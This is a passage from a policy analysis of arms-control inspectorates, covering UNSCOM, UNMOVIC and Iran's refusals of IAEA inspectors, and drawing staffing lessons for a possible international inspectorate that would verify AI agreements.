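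Ritter offered partial support. He told Frontline that he had once noticed suspicious activity that he thought the United States was running under UNSCOM's cover without Ekéus's approval. He took his concerns to Duelfer, who, by Ritter's account, advised him to "stop digging" or face trouble with the FBI. Ritter gave Duelfer a memo and did not pursue the matter, explaining that he was an American "above all else". He refused to say whether the activity involved the antennas. The evidence for this operation is therefore weaker than for the takeover, although the administration's refusal to deny it is some evidence that it took place.

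Iraq had accused the inspectors of spying for years and treated the reports as proof. In 2002 its UN ambassador circulated a new interview with Ekéus (Aldouri, 2002, in *Ekeus accuses the United States of spying on Iraq*), along with a demand for a UN investigation and a claim to compensation. In it, Ekéus said that the United States had placed two people in UNSCOM as experts and had sought information about Saddam's whereabouts, which was outside the mandate. Iraq's covering letter left out that he did not think the Americans had achieved their aim, and that he said every permanent member of the Security Council except China had pressured the inspectors.

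### The bombing of December 1998

In December 1998 Butler reported to the Security Council that Iraq was still obstructing inspections. He withdrew his staff, and on 16 December the United States and Britain began four days of bombing, Operation Desert Fox, without the Council's approval. The attack raised two questions about UNSCOM's independence: whether its intelligence had helped to choose the targets, and whether Butler had written his report to suit Washington.

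Ritter believed that information from UNSCOM's inspections had been used to choose bombing targets. He told Frontline that bombs had hit the sleeping quarters of a Special Republican Guard commander and of Saddam's bodyguards at a barracks in Tikrit, and that only his inspection team could have known about those quarters. Butler strongly doubted that the inspections had been used this way, since the Pentagon had many other sources. Officials told Time that the intercepts contained details of possible targets but had helped "only moderately".

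William Arkin, an American military analyst, went further, writing that Annan's office had hired him in 1998 to look into the allegations against UNSCOM, and that eavesdropping had mapped Saddam's inner circle and guard force. He thought the intelligence was so good that the Clinton administration could not resist an attack whose real purpose was to kill Saddam or open the way for a coup. The passage appears in a reader discussion in *They've Been Lying since 1991* (emptywheel, 2005). If Annan's office did hire Arkin, it had taken the allegations more seriously than its statement about rumours suggested.

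The choice of targets fits Arkin's theory but could have other explanations. The Arms Control Association noted that the Pentagon's list included security forces, presidential palaces and the Republican Guard but no suspected chemical or biological production plants. A government trying to weaken Saddam's regime would have picked such targets even without UNSCOM's recordings, and would have left out the plants if it wanted to avoid releasing toxins. The officials' admission to Time is better evidence that the material had some military use, though it does not show that any particular bombing depended on it.

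Ritter also thought that Butler had let Washington decide what UNSCOM did. He complained that in 1998 Butler had cancelled or postponed inspections that the Americans found too confrontational, including one at the headquarters of Iraq's ruling party. Butler told Frontline that the United States and others had expressed concern about Ritter, and that he had refused some of Ritter's plans because they would have failed and harmed UNSCOM politically. Ritter had also described a meeting with the US secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, which Butler said never took place.

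Washington faced two apparently conflicting accusations, that it blocked confrontations and that it used Butler's report to start one. David Kay, an American who had led nuclear inspections in Iraq, explained that the administration publicly demanded tough inspections while privately asking UNSCOM not to provoke a crisis that would split the Security Council. By this account, the United States wanted to choose when a confrontation would happen.

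Butler told Scoblic that the bombing surprised him and that his reports simply stated what UNSCOM and Iraq had each done. But FAIR, an American media watchdog, quotes a Washington Post report that he had ordered his inspectors out in anticipation of an attack. Both accounts can be true, since a cautious chairman would evacuate his staff even if he thought an attack was only likely. Butler also dismissed the idea that the United States had co-opted him, recalling that a former head of the US arms control agency used to call him "Red Richard" for supporting a nuclear test ban.

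Whether or not American pressure influenced Butler's report, it is hard for the head of an inspectorate to look independent when one government supplies his spy plane and intercepts, then goes to war based on his findings. Russia had long wanted Butler removed and used the reports of spying to press its case, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Moscow Slams UNSCOM Chief*. In February 1999, Butler announced he would not seek another term.

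### How far secondment was to blame

An obvious argument against secondment is that some of the people governments lent to UNSCOM reported back to those governments. Butler told Scoblic he was "perfectly aware" that members of his staff were leaking assessments to their governments, and added that he meant countries other than the United States. Ritter said that Russian, French and Chinese inspectors told their governments about Gateway, and that those governments told Iraq.

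One reply is that secondment cannot explain why UNSCOM lost its access to Iraq, because Iraq would have obstructed the inspectors whoever employed them. It did so from the start. In 1991 Iraqi soldiers fired over the heads of a team chasing trucks that carried uranium enrichment equipment. In 1992 Iraq kept inspectors out of its agriculture ministry until a crowd and a knife attack drove them away. It stopped inspections in August 1998 and monitoring in October, months before newspapers published the spying stories.

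The spying contributed more to UNSCOM's failure to return. Ritter argued that Iraq had obstructed the commission for seven years without destroying it, so the cause must lie elsewhere, and he blamed Butler and Washington. Kay thought the real problem was Iraq's behaviour and that Ritter had helped to end UNSCOM by talking about the spying. Both accounts leave out the role of Russia, France and China, which had been calling for an end to sanctions for years, partly for commercial reasons, and already had grounds for wanting a gentler inspectorate. The reports of spying gave them a much better argument for one.

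Another reply is that UNSCOM could not have overcome Iraq's concealment without intelligence. The evidence for this is strong for photographs and tips. Kay said he did not think he would ever have found anything without satellite photographs and similar help, and in 1995 an Israeli tip led divers to dozens of banned missile gyroscopes in the Tigris. The case for radio interception, which did the most to ruin UNSCOM's reputation, is weaker because the transcripts arrived too late to guide an inspection.

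Secondment also explains only part of the failure. The UN employed Ritter directly, and he still felt unable to expose what he believed was an American operation. The 1998 takeover depended less on who paid the inspectors than on who owned the listening equipment and could decode the results. The antennas required technicians on loan, but UNSCOM also had to accept a free communications system that it could not examine thoroughly. An inspectorate that paid all its own staff but accepted the same equipment would still have been vulnerable to spying.

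For AI, who builds the monitoring equipment may matter more than who employs the inspectors, because the countries best able to build monitoring devices for data centres would also be the most interested in each other's computing. An inspectorate could reduce the risk by using open designs, letting the host country examine each device before installation, as the INF Treaty did, and doing its own data analysis. UNSCOM had the right to install whatever equipment it chose, but a country that joined an agreement freely could end inspections if it found even one hidden circuit.

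In March 1999, according to Springer, a UN panel on Iraq's disarmament wanted future monitoring to be at least as intrusive as before, but advised UNSCOM to use UN employees instead of experts on loan wherever possible. Of the panel's 20 members, 14 came from UNSCOM and the IAEA. UNSCOM never had the chance to follow the staffing advice, but the founders of its successor, UNMOVIC, tried to.

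## How UNMOVIC was staffed after UNSCOM

On 17 December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC. The new commission had the same task and rights of access in Iraq, but most of its inspectors would work for the UN instead of their own governments. UNMOVIC is the closest we have to a second trial of UNSCOM under different staffing rules, although much else had changed by the time its inspectors reached Iraq.

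The Council set out the staffing rules in resolution 1284, which it adopted by 11 votes to none. China, France, Malaysia and Russia abstained. China's representative complained that UNSCOM had misled the Council, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Establishes New Monitoring Commission for Iraq* (1999). Inspectors were to be international civil servants under Article 100 of the UN Charter, which forbids them to take instructions from any government and forbids governments to try to influence them. The Council also wanted recruits from "the broadest possible geographical base".

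The first chairman was Hans Blix, a former Swedish foreign minister who had run the IAEA from 1981 to 1997. He worked out the details in UNMOVIC's *Organizational plan for the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission* (2000), which the Council approved that April. The table compares the new arrangements with UNSCOM's.

| | UNSCOM | UNMOVIC |
|---|---|---|
| Employer of most inspectors | Their own governments | The UN |
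| Experts lent free of charge | The usual arrangement | Only in special circumstances, with the chairman's approval |
| Training | In Bahrain before each mission | A basic course of about three to five weeks, before anyone joined the roster |
| Commissioners advising the chairman | 20, meeting about twice a year | 16, meeting at least four times a year |
| Money | Frozen Iraqi assets and gifts, then Iraqi oil revenue | A share of Iraqi oil revenue |
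| Intelligence | Exchanged with several governments | Received through one office, with nothing given in return |

UNMOVIC still accepted some help in kind. Its *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003) records that New Zealand supplied medical and communications staff and that the United States again flew a U-2 for the inspectors. But the U-2 first flew nearly twelve weeks after inspections began, and a French Mirage joined it nine days later. UNMOVIC also bought commercial satellite images, so it depended less on one government's aircraft than UNSCOM had.

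UNMOVIC was funded by a small portion of the money from the oil-for-food programme, according to its *Basic facts* (2002). Under that programme, the UN let Iraq export oil to pay for humanitarian goods. No member state could weaken the commission by paying its contribution late, although the Security Council had to keep renewing the programme. An AI agreement that states joined freely could not be funded this way, because there would be no defeated country to charge.

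The commissioners included one from each of the Council's five permanent members. Blix hoped they would discuss disputes more freely than the Council could, but he kept the decisions for himself. He also left out a group of political advisers that Russia had wanted inside UNMOVIC to handle friction with Iraq.

### A roster of people on call

Iraq refused to admit UNMOVIC, so Blix had to build an inspectorate without knowing when it would start work. He hired a core staff in New York and trained a larger roster of outside experts, who would receive UN contracts when he called on them. In November 2001, according to UNMOVIC's *Seventh quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2001), there were 46 professionals of 24 nationalities at headquarters and 180 experts of 36 nationalities on the roster. A year later, the numbers were 73 and 267. By the end of February 2003, UNMOVIC had trained 380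 people of 55 nationalities.

The courses covered weapons technology, the civilian industries that could hide it, monitoring techniques and safety. They also taught recruits about Iraqi sensitivities and how to handle confrontations. Some recruits took advanced courses in biological weapons or missiles, or a chemical course that China hosted in Beijing. UNMOVIC's staff also drafted a handbook so that inspectors in the field would not have to search several resolutions to find their rights.

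This preparation let UNMOVIC start quickly. The Council adopted a tougher resolution, 1441, on 8 November 2002. UNMOVIC's *Eleventh quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2002) records that the first 11 inspectors landed on 25 November, and they began inspecting two days later, well within the 45 days the Council had allowed. By late January UNMOVIC had 100 inspectors in Iraq, according to the IAEA (2003). A month later, while inspectors were rotating, it had 202 staff there from 60 countries, including 84 inspectors.

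A roster could suit an AI inspectorate, because researchers who would not give up their careers might agree to serve for a few months. But the first UNMOVIC recruits may have waited more than two years between basic training and their first inspection, and AI researchers would need retraining after that long.

### The cost in experience

As the first inspectors arrived, The Christian Science Monitor's *Inexperience marks team of inspectors* reported that about three-quarters of UNMOVIC's roughly 270 inspectors had never been to Iraq. Tim McCarthy, who had taken part in 15 UNSCOM inspections, told the paper he had needed five or six visits to begin to grasp the scope of Iraq's weapons programmes.

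*Iraq* (Squassoni, 2003), a report for the US Congress, summarises critics' argument that the UN contracts might deter the best-qualified people, who would have to give up seniority and benefits at home for a short-term job with no career path. The argument is plausible and would also apply to well-paid AI researchers.

UNMOVIC's new rules did not bar UNSCOM's veterans, who could apply in competition with outsiders. Some governments wanted none of them back, but Blix refused to exclude them, saying in Arms Control Today's *Anticipating Inspections* that he wanted "both innovation and institutional memory". By then at least two-thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had left, most of them after inspections collapsed at the end of 1998, so even under the old system of staff loans the commission would have had to replace most of its staff or persuade them to return.

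Former inspectors disagreed about how much expertise the job required. One UNSCOM veteran who trained UNMOVIC's recruits, quoted by Squassoni, said an inspector only had to "spot deviations from the norm". Jonathan Tucker, who had inspected biological sites for UNSCOM, warned that the clues could be very subtle. Both could be right about different tasks. In AI inspections, for example, counting chips takes less expertise than reading training code.

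UNMOVIC's wider recruitment did not satisfy everyone. Press reports counted 27 Americans, 25 French, 22 Russians and 13 Britons, together about a third of the total, though UNMOVIC would not confirm the figures. The Arab League complained that there were at most three Arabs. Blix had warned in 2000 that some regions, notably Africa, had few weapons experts to recruit.

Tucker's experience suggests that a UN salary would not make inspectors neutral. He recalled that French and Russian colleagues at UNSCOM tended to give Iraq the benefit of the doubt, while the Americans and British were much more sceptical. Article 100 of the UN Charter bars staff from taking instructions from governments, but it cannot remove the assumptions they bring from home. Mixing nationalities within each team would probably help more.

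### Intelligence in one direction

Blix wanted intelligence from governments because, he said, defectors did not come to UNMOVIC. But he would not give governments information from inspections in return, and he promised to dismiss anyone he found also working for another agency. One official received all the intelligence and shared it only with Blix and the people Blix named. The government that supplied the intelligence decided whether inspectors could act on it.

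The rule could not be absolute. Blix accepted that his staff would sometimes have to tell intelligence agencies what UNMOVIC was interested in, and a list of questions can reveal much about what an inspectorate has seen.

In *Why Iraq Will Defeat Arms Inspectors* (The New York Times, 2002), Gary Milhollin and Kelly Motz, who followed Iraq's weapons programmes from Washington, argued that the rule would deprive inspectors of useful information by removing agencies' main incentive to supply it. About a dozen countries did supply some, and UNMOVIC used much of it. The United States was slower. Squassoni reports that Colin Powell, the secretary of state, said on 9 January 2003 that significant sharing had begun only a few days earlier and that Washington was still holding back sensitive material.

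Much of the intelligence that arrived was of little use. On 6 February Blix told the British prime minister, Tony Blair, that intelligence leads had produced only one success, according to the Iraq Inquiry's *Iraq WMD assessments, October 2002 to March 2003*. He seems to have meant documents on uranium enrichment that inspectors found in a private house. No agency could have led inspectors to stockpiles that did not exist, so Iraq in 2003 was a poor test of the one-way rule and of whether agencies will help an inspectorate that gives them nothing back.

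### What the inspectors found

UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, 88 of them new, before leaving on 18 March 2003, according to Arms Control Today's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*. Its force of about 100 averaged between six and seven inspections a day. UNMOVIC reported in February that Iraq had let inspectors in promptly in nearly every case and that they had seen no convincing evidence of advance warning. Under UNSCOM, by contrast, the Iraqis had nearly always known beforehand what inspectors were looking for, according to Milhollin and Motz.

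The inspectors found no sign that Iraq had resumed its banned programmes. They did find a few undeclared items, including some empty chemical warheads and more missile engines than Iraq had admitted importing. UNMOVIC asked to interview 54 Iraqi scientists in private but interviewed only 14 of them that way.

UNMOVIC's most important ruling was that the Al Samoud 2, a missile Iraq had declared, could fly further than the 150 kilometres the Security Council allowed. UNMOVIC's staff assessed the missile, then consulted experts from China, France, Germany, Britain, Ukraine and the United States before reaching that conclusion. Iraq destroyed 72 of the missiles under supervision. An AI inspectorate could convene a similar panel when deciding whether a model exceeded an agreed limit, since a state would find it harder to dismiss a judgement shared by experts from rival countries.

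*Wilful Blindness or Blissful Ignorance*, a study of US intelligence on Iraq, recounts that the final American-led search after the invasion also found no banned weapons programmes. UNMOVIC's limited findings were correct, but it had never declared Iraq disarmed. According to the United Nations' *UN Inspectors Found No Evidence of Prohibited Weapons Programmes* (2003), Blix told the Council in his last briefing that the list of unaccounted-for weapons was as long as ever, but that it was "not justified to jump to the conclusion that something exists".

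The staffing rules deserve only limited credit for this result. Iraq had no stockpiles, so even an incompetent inspectorate would have found none, and the undeclared warheads and engines are only modest evidence that UNMOVIC would have found a real programme. According to the study of US intelligence, UNSCOM removed Iraq's chemical and biological weapons in the 1990s, though Iraq had also destroyed many itself. UNSCOM's borrowed staff therefore faced a much harder search than UNMOVIC's UN employees.

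UNMOVIC's better access also had other causes. According to RFE/RL's *Iraq Report* (2000), Blix suggested that his plan would interest Iraq because UNSCOM's staff had remained under their governments' control, or at least felt loyal to them. Iraq still kept the new inspectors out for nearly three years. In a January 2003 speech reproduced by The Wednesday Report, Blix told the Security Council that Iraq gave way only after appeals from Kofi Annan and Arab states and pressure from the United States and others. By then Iraq faced the threat of invasion. Resolution 1441 had also ended the special procedures for presidential sites, and the inspectors had better detectors than UNSCOM's.

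The comparison is better evidence against the critics' strongest claim. Milhollin and Motz had predicted that inspections under UNMOVIC's rules would never work, partly because UN bureaucracy would hamper the staff. Whatever made Iraq admit inspectors, UN employees with a few weeks' training went on to inspect hundreds of sites at short notice. The inspections lasted less than four months, which is too short to show whether UN contracts keep spies out.

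### The pressure on Blix

Blix had said in 2000 that he was not obliged to give an individual Council member anything that resolution 1284 did not call for. The United States tested this in early 2003, when it was preparing for war and wanted evidence that Iraq was hiding weapons. American newspapers had already run headlines such as "Hans the Timid". On 5 February Powell gave the Council his own account of Iraqi concealment. According to an Arms Control Association review of his memoir, Blix later acknowledged that the speech was probably meant to discredit his inspectors' work.

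Blix responded by reporting evidence against each side's position. On 27 January he told the Council that Iraq was cooperating "rather well" on access but not on substance, and the White House cited the inspectors' reports as proof that Iraq was not complying. The day after Powell's speech, Blix raised several questions about it with Blair. On 7 March he said that inspectors had faced relatively few difficulties, far fewer than UNSCOM had.

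Blix's accounts of the pressure are not entirely consistent. In June 2003 he told the Guardian that Washington had pressed his inspectors for more damning language and was upset that they had not made more of cluster bombs and a drone they had found (Dawn's *Blix denounces US officials*). The day the interview appeared, he said that the administration had criticised him but had not pressured him (Fox News' *Blix denies report he called U.S. officials bastards*). In 2004 he said Vice President Dick Cheney was his main opponent in the administration and called him "disdainful" of inspections, Voice of America reported. American officials most likely let him know what they wanted without ordering or threatening him.

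Blix stayed in office until his contract ended that June, unlike José Bustani, the OPCW head, whom member states had dismissed the year before. Blix's position protected his reports, but the United States did not have to wait for them. Annan withdrew all UN staff from Iraq on 18 March, and the invasion began the next day. The American-led coalition set up its own units to search for weapons, and by the end of May it had not asked UNMOVIC for information or help.

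## Iran's rejection of IAEA inspectors

A state that accepts inspections by agreement usually keeps a right to refuse individual inspectors. Iran has used that right against dozens of IAEA inspectors since 2006. In 2023 it barred some of the agency's leading uranium enrichment specialists, and the head of the agency conceded that the rules allowed it. Iraq, by contrast, had no legal right to choose among UNMOVIC's inspectors, because the Security Council had imposed them.

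### How a state accepts or refuses an inspector

Under INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's model for its agreements with states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Director-General writes to the state with the name, qualifications, nationality and grade of each official he proposes as an inspector. The state has 30 days to say whether it accepts. The Director-General can designate only those it accepts, and the state can object to any of them at any time afterwards. The agency must then propose someone else. The model does not require the state to give a reason.

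If a state repeatedly refuses inspectors in a way that would impede inspections, the Director-General can refer the matter to the Board of Governors, the 35 states that oversee the agency, "with a view to appropriate action". The model safeguards agreement sets no limit on the number of refusals and does not define appropriate action. The IAEA had almost the same procedure in the early 1960s, before the Non-Proliferation Treaty existed.

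Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, the OPCW's secretariat sends one list of proposed inspectors to every member state. Anyone on the list counts as accepted by a state unless that state objects in writing within 30 days of acknowledging receipt.

| | IAEA model agreement | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the names | The state concerned | All member states |
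| Time to reply | 30 days from receiving the proposal | 30 days from acknowledging the list |
| If the state stays silent | The inspector has not been accepted | The inspector has been accepted |
| Objection to an inspector already accepted | Allowed at any time | Allowed at any time, but takes effect after 30 days |
| Objection after notice of an inspection | Not ruled out | Cannot remove anyone named for that inspection |
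| Who considers repeated refusals | Board of Governors | Executive Council |

The chemical rules make it harder to disrupt a particular visit, because a state cannot wait to see who is coming and then remove the best expert from the team. IAEA notices also name the inspectors, sometimes a week ahead, but the model's designation clauses do not stop the state from objecting at that point.

Neither set of rules prevents a state from refusing the same expert earlier. The Convention requires each state to accept enough inspectors to allow for rotation, but this concerns only their number. A more useful clause lets the OPCW's Director-General refer the matter to the Executive Council if refusals hamper the secretariat's work in some other way, which could include a loss of expertise.

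### The 38 inspectors of 2007

Iran's largest refusal followed a Security Council resolution of 23 December 2006, which ordered it to suspend uranium enrichment. Its parliament responded by requiring the government to "revise" cooperation with the IAEA, according to Arms Control Today's *ElBaradei*. On 17 January 2007 the agency received a letter in which Iran objected to 38 inspectors it had previously accepted. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2007) records that Iran also turned down ten people the agency had proposed as replacements for departing staff.

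The agency kept the inspectors' nationalities confidential, but Lewis (2007), in *Two Can Play at This Game*, a post on an arms control blog, listed them as French, British, German and Canadian. An unnamed Iranian diplomat said Iran was excluding inspectors who neglected their proper duties and behaved unprofessionally, according to Iran Watch's *Iran Bans 38 IAEA Inspectors* (2007). That is hard to believe of 38 people who all came from four Western countries. The timing makes retaliation for the resolution much more likely.

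The exclusions seem to have done only modest damage. The IAEA had more than 200 inspectors in its Iran pool, and a diplomat quoted by Oneindia (2007) thought only a few of those excluded were Iran specialists who helped write the agency's reports. *Statement by IAEA Spokesperson, Melissa Fleming on Iran* (Fleming, 2007) said enough inspectors remained to do the work. In its note to Tehran, however, the agency warned that the exclusions would reduce its flexibility and make its use of resources less efficient, and it asked Iran to reconsider. By late February it had received no reply.

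### The two inspectors of 2010 and the accusation of leaks

In 2010 Iran rejected two IAEA inspectors because of what the agency had reported after their visits. During a visit in January, inspectors had learned, presumably from Iranian technicians, that a laboratory was researching pyroprocessing, a high-temperature method that can produce uranium metal. When inspectors returned in April, the equipment was gone, according to Crail's *IAEA, Iran Clash on Inspections Report*. The IAEA reported this on 31 May. Iran denied both the research and the removal, and on 10 June it told the agency it would no longer accept the two inspectors.

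Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's nuclear organisation, said that the inspectors' report was false and that they had disclosed its contents before the IAEA had reviewed it, The Independent reported. He did not name the inspectors. A week before the exclusion, Iran had warned in general terms that if confidential information leaked, its "first reaction" would be to exclude the inspectors concerned, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2010).

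Iran had a right to expect confidentiality. The model agreement forbids the agency to pass on what it learns, except to staff who need the information and, to the extent necessary, to the Board. But a report that goes to 35 governments could be leaked by any of them. In 2023, for example, Agence France-Presse saw a confidential IAEA report on Iran. Excluding the inspectors who collected the information punishes them regardless of who leaked it, and may make their colleagues more cautious about what they write down.

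The agency replied that it had full confidence in the two inspectors and that its report was accurate. Amano added in *Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano* that both had long experience in Iran and knew the nuclear fuel cycle well. In his report, he again asked Iran to take back the 38, along with four experienced inspectors it had excluded from 2006 onwards. The two from 2010 brought the total to 44, consistent with the Associated Press (2010) count of "more than 40" over four years.

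The Board then argued over whether Iran had broken its agreement. Iran's ambassador, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, said Iran had accepted 150 inspectors, of whom about ten were usually at work there. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of 118 developing countries that included Iran, pointed out that states did not have to justify their refusals. The United States replied that the Board should take up the matter under the clause on repeated refusals, and that it was "unprecedented" for a state to ban inspectors for reporting accurately. A former IAEA safeguards official told Crail that an arbitration tribunal would probably not rule against Iran, and that the Director-General could do little except describe the obstruction in his reports.

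Iran and the IAEA used different tests for whether inspections had been impeded. Iran had a good defence if only a shortage of inspectors counts, since it had accepted about fifteen times as many as it usually received, but the agency had the better case if losing inspectors who know the sites also counts. The agreement does not settle which test applies, and the states that have to receive inspectors have an interest in keeping it vague.

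### The specialists excluded in 2023

In September 2023 Iran excluded far fewer inspectors than in 2007 but did more harm. In *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran*, Grossi (2023) said the excluded inspectors were among the agency's most experienced experts, had unique knowledge of enrichment technology, and had done essential work at Iran's enrichment plants. This exclusion and another recent one removed about a third of the core group of experienced inspectors assigned to Iran.

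DW reported that Iranian media and a Western diplomat put the number of rejected inspectors at eight. VOA reported that a diplomatic source had told Agence France-Presse that French and German citizens were among them. According to Iran Daily's *IAEA inspectors expelled over their countries' hostile stances*, Mohammad Eslami, who by then headed Iran's nuclear organisation, said that they came from three European countries with hostile policies. He also said that they had not visited Iran for several years and that the agency still had 127 approved inspectors. Eslami and Grossi could both be right if the inspectors' work at the enrichment plants was some years old. But an agency report carried by SpaceWar said that another diplomat still considered them crucial because of their "rare expertise and knowledge of the locations".

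Eight people were only about 6% of the inspectors Iran had accepted. If they made up most of the third that the core group lost, that group had numbered roughly 25. Iran could therefore truthfully say it had left the agency more than enough inspectors, even though the agency had lost a large part of its ability to inspect enrichment plants.

Iran's foreign ministry called the move a response to "political abuses" by the United States, France, Germany and Britain. Eslami accused the inspectors of having "politically oriented agendas", according to Arms Control Today's *IAEA Condemns Iran for Failure to Cooperate*. The ministry's explanation is more revealing because it treats employees of an international agency as representatives of their home countries. UNSCOM had shown that suspecting inspectors of serving their own governments can be justified, but the ministry was objecting to the policies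 of four governments, and that objection would have applied to any of their citizens.

Grossi called the decision "disproportionate and unprecedented", although he acknowledged that the agreement formally permitted it. Iran had excluded nearly five times as many people in 2007, so the decision was unprecedented at most in the expertise it removed. Grossi asked Iran to reverse it, and Eslami answered that he was "exploring possibilities" (IAEA 2023). In June 2024, nearly nine months after the decision, the Board called on Iran to take the inspectors back (IAEA 2024), but it could not compel Iran to do so.

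### Refusing inspectors and refusing inspections

Inspections continued after each of these refusals. IAEA staff were inside the enrichment plant at Natanz on 17 February 2007, a month after Iran excluded the 38 inspectors. In the summer of 2010 they were still visiting the new plant at Fordow about once a month. Iran reduced the quality of the inspections by limiting who came, but it did not give other governments the clear breach that barring all inspectors would have been.

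On 13 June 2025 Israel attacked several Iranian nuclear facilities, and the United States later joined in. The IAEA stopped its verification work and, according to Grossi (2025) in *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*, had withdrawn all its inspectors by the end of the month because of the danger. On 25 June Iran's parliament passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency, and the president approved it on 2 July. Grossi responded that a national law can bind people inside Iran but cannot change the agency's rights under the safeguards agreement, which remained in force.

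On 9 September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections. By November inspectors had visited many of the undamaged facilities but none of those attacked, according to the IAEA (2025). In February 2026 renewed fighting led the agency to stop all its field work again. By 8 June it had carried out only one more inspection, at the Bushehr nuclear power plant, the IAEA (2026) reported. By then it had been unable to verify 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium for almost a year.

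Better designation rules could help when inspectors return, although they would not have prevented these events. The agency has lost track of material at the damaged sites and would have to reconstruct what happened to it. Inspectors who knew those plants before the attacks would be especially useful for this, and Iran had already excluded several of them.

### Nationality and competence

Both agencies have to hire competent staff from a wide range of countries. The Chemical Weapons Convention makes efficiency, competence and integrity the "paramount consideration" in hiring, with "due regard" to recruiting from as many regions as possible. The IAEA's statute puts competence first in similar words, and adds that recruiters should consider what each member contributes. Neither text sets national quotas, so the balance depends on how each Director-General fills vacancies.

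On 30 November 2023, the OPCW's members adopted an Action Plan on Geographical Representation to widen recruitment further. This goal can conflict with rehiring experienced staff, because a post given to a returning expert is not open to a newcomer from an underrepresented country. In March 2025, the Executive Council allowed the OPCW to rehire a limited number of former staff whom its tenure limit would otherwise have kept out. According to the OPCW (2025), the Council also asked for annual reports on how this affected progress towards wider recruitment.

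The IAEA tries to ease the conflict by training more people. Its *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes a nine-month traineeship that has taken 191 people from 75 states since 1983. The eight trainees in 2024 all came from countries in Africa, the Middle East or South-East Asia, such as Rwanda, Kuwait and Thailand. The IAEA is also seeking money from donors for up to 20 junior technical posts under a newer programme, and has received applications from people of more than 100 nationalities. New inspectors take a six-month introductory course, which 11 people completed in the year to June 2025.

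These programmes widen the pool slowly. The traineeship has trained 191 people in about four decades, fewer than five a year, and is partly meant to send them home with useful skills. A six-month course can teach someone to inspect a reactor, but it can't give them years of experience with centrifuges. France, Germany and Britain all have enrichment industries, so they are obvious places to find people with that experience, but Iran considered their governments among the most hostile. Replacing one of their specialists with someone from a country that has never enriched uranium might improve the agency's geographical balance but weaken its inspections.

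### American and Chinese specialists

This conflict would be sharper for an AI inspectorate. Several countries have centrifuge experts, but most specialists in frontier AI are probably in the United States and China, the two countries whose compliance would matter most. Each would have reason to reject inspectors from the other, and both might reject a Chinese citizen who had spent a career in an American laboratory.

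A government could refuse a small share of an AI inspectorate's inspectors and still exclude a large share of those with a particular skill. Suppose that the inspectorate has 100 inspectors, 20 of whom can read training code: eight Americans, six Chinese and six from other countries. If China refuses the eight Americans, it excludes 8% of all inspectors but 40% of those who can read the code. If the United States refuses the six Chinese, it excludes 6% and 30% respectively. Either government could point out, as Iran did, that it had accepted over 90% of the list.

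When one state's facility is on another state's territory, the Chemical Weapons Convention requires inspectors whom both states have accepted. If an AI agreement copied this rule for data centres that American companies run overseas, either the United States or the host country could refuse an inspector.

### Capping refusals

An agreement could limit the share of inspectors that a state may refuse. The Board could then enforce a number instead of arguing about whether inspections had been impeded. But the Iranian cases show that the percentage chosen matters less than the total it is calculated from.

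| Iran's refusal | Inspectors excluded | Inspectors accepted at the time | Share excluded | Would a 10% cap have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2007 | 38 | More than 200 | Just under 19% | Yes |
| June 2010 | 2 | About 150 | About 1% | Only if it counted earlier refusals |
| September 2023 | 8 | About 135 | About 6% | Only if it counted earlier refusals |

These shares are rough because they mix figures from Iranian officials, diplomats and the agency, and they leave out the ten newcomers Iran turned down in 2007. Still, a 10% cap on each round would have allowed the refusal that apparently did the most harm to the agency's expertise and blocked the one that did the least.

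A cap for each speciality would work better. If Iran could have refused no more than a tenth of the enrichment experts, its refusals in 2023 would clearly have broken the rule. In the invented AI example, the same limit would let each government refuse two of the 20 code specialists, so neither could exclude everyone of the other's nationality. The inspectorate would have to publish who belonged to which speciality, and states would dispute the categories. It might also need an exception for inspectors against whom a state had specific evidence, such as the convictions and expulsions that START I recognised as grounds for refusal.

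The United States and China probably would not sign such a rule, because each would have to admit some of the other's leading AI experts to its most valuable sites. Even if they signed, either could later change its mind and refuse an inspector a visa. They might more easily accept the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule that a state cannot remove an inspector from a team after receiving notice of a visit. That would at least stop a government with something to hide from removing the inspector it most feared at the last minute.

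### Mixed-nationality teams

The rules could also require every team to include several nationalities, perhaps with one American and one Chinese specialist on each visit to a frontier laboratory. The two could check each other's judgement, and neither government could easily dismiss a conclusion its own citizen had signed, as with the experts UNMOVIC consulted about Iraq's missiles.

Mixed teams would do little about espionage, since an American on a mixed team in China would see much the same equipment as an American on any other team. They also work only if the host has accepted the rival's citizens, so they would need a cap on refusals. They would quickly strain the supply of specialists too. With eight American and six Chinese code specialists, the inspectorate could send out no more than six mixed teams at once, leaving two Americans without partners.

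Teams of mixed nationality would be easier to arrange away from the sites. The IAEA already sends samples to a network of 26 laboratories, in countries including the United States, China and Russia, so that no single country has to do the analysis. The Chemical Weapons Convention bars a refused inspector only from working on the territory of the state that refused them. Under a similar rule, an American whom China had refused could still study Chinese records at headquarters.

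### Inspectors from third countries

The inspectorate could also use inspectors from other countries instead of sending American and Chinese citizens to each other's sites. This is probably the best answer for counting chips and checking serial numbers, because a good technician from almost any country could learn the work in a few months. It would also give other states a real part in an agreement that might otherwise involve only two governments.

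Iran's choices suggest that inspected states do not always see third countries as neutral. Its main adversary was the United States, yet the inspectors it excluded in 2007 and 2023 were reportedly French, German, British and Canadian. China might likewise distrust specialists from America's allies almost as much as Americans, and the United States might distrust people from China's close partners. Each further objection would shrink a group that, in the invented example, was only six people for every frontier laboratory in the world.

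The inspectorate could send third-country inspectors to the sites and have American and Chinese experts analyse the results together at headquarters. But states will not let everything leave the site. Even the IAEA's model agreement allows a state to keep especially sensitive design information on its own premises, where inspectors have to go to read it. A state would probably want the same rule for training code and model weights, and the specialists best able to examine them might be the ones it had refused to admit.

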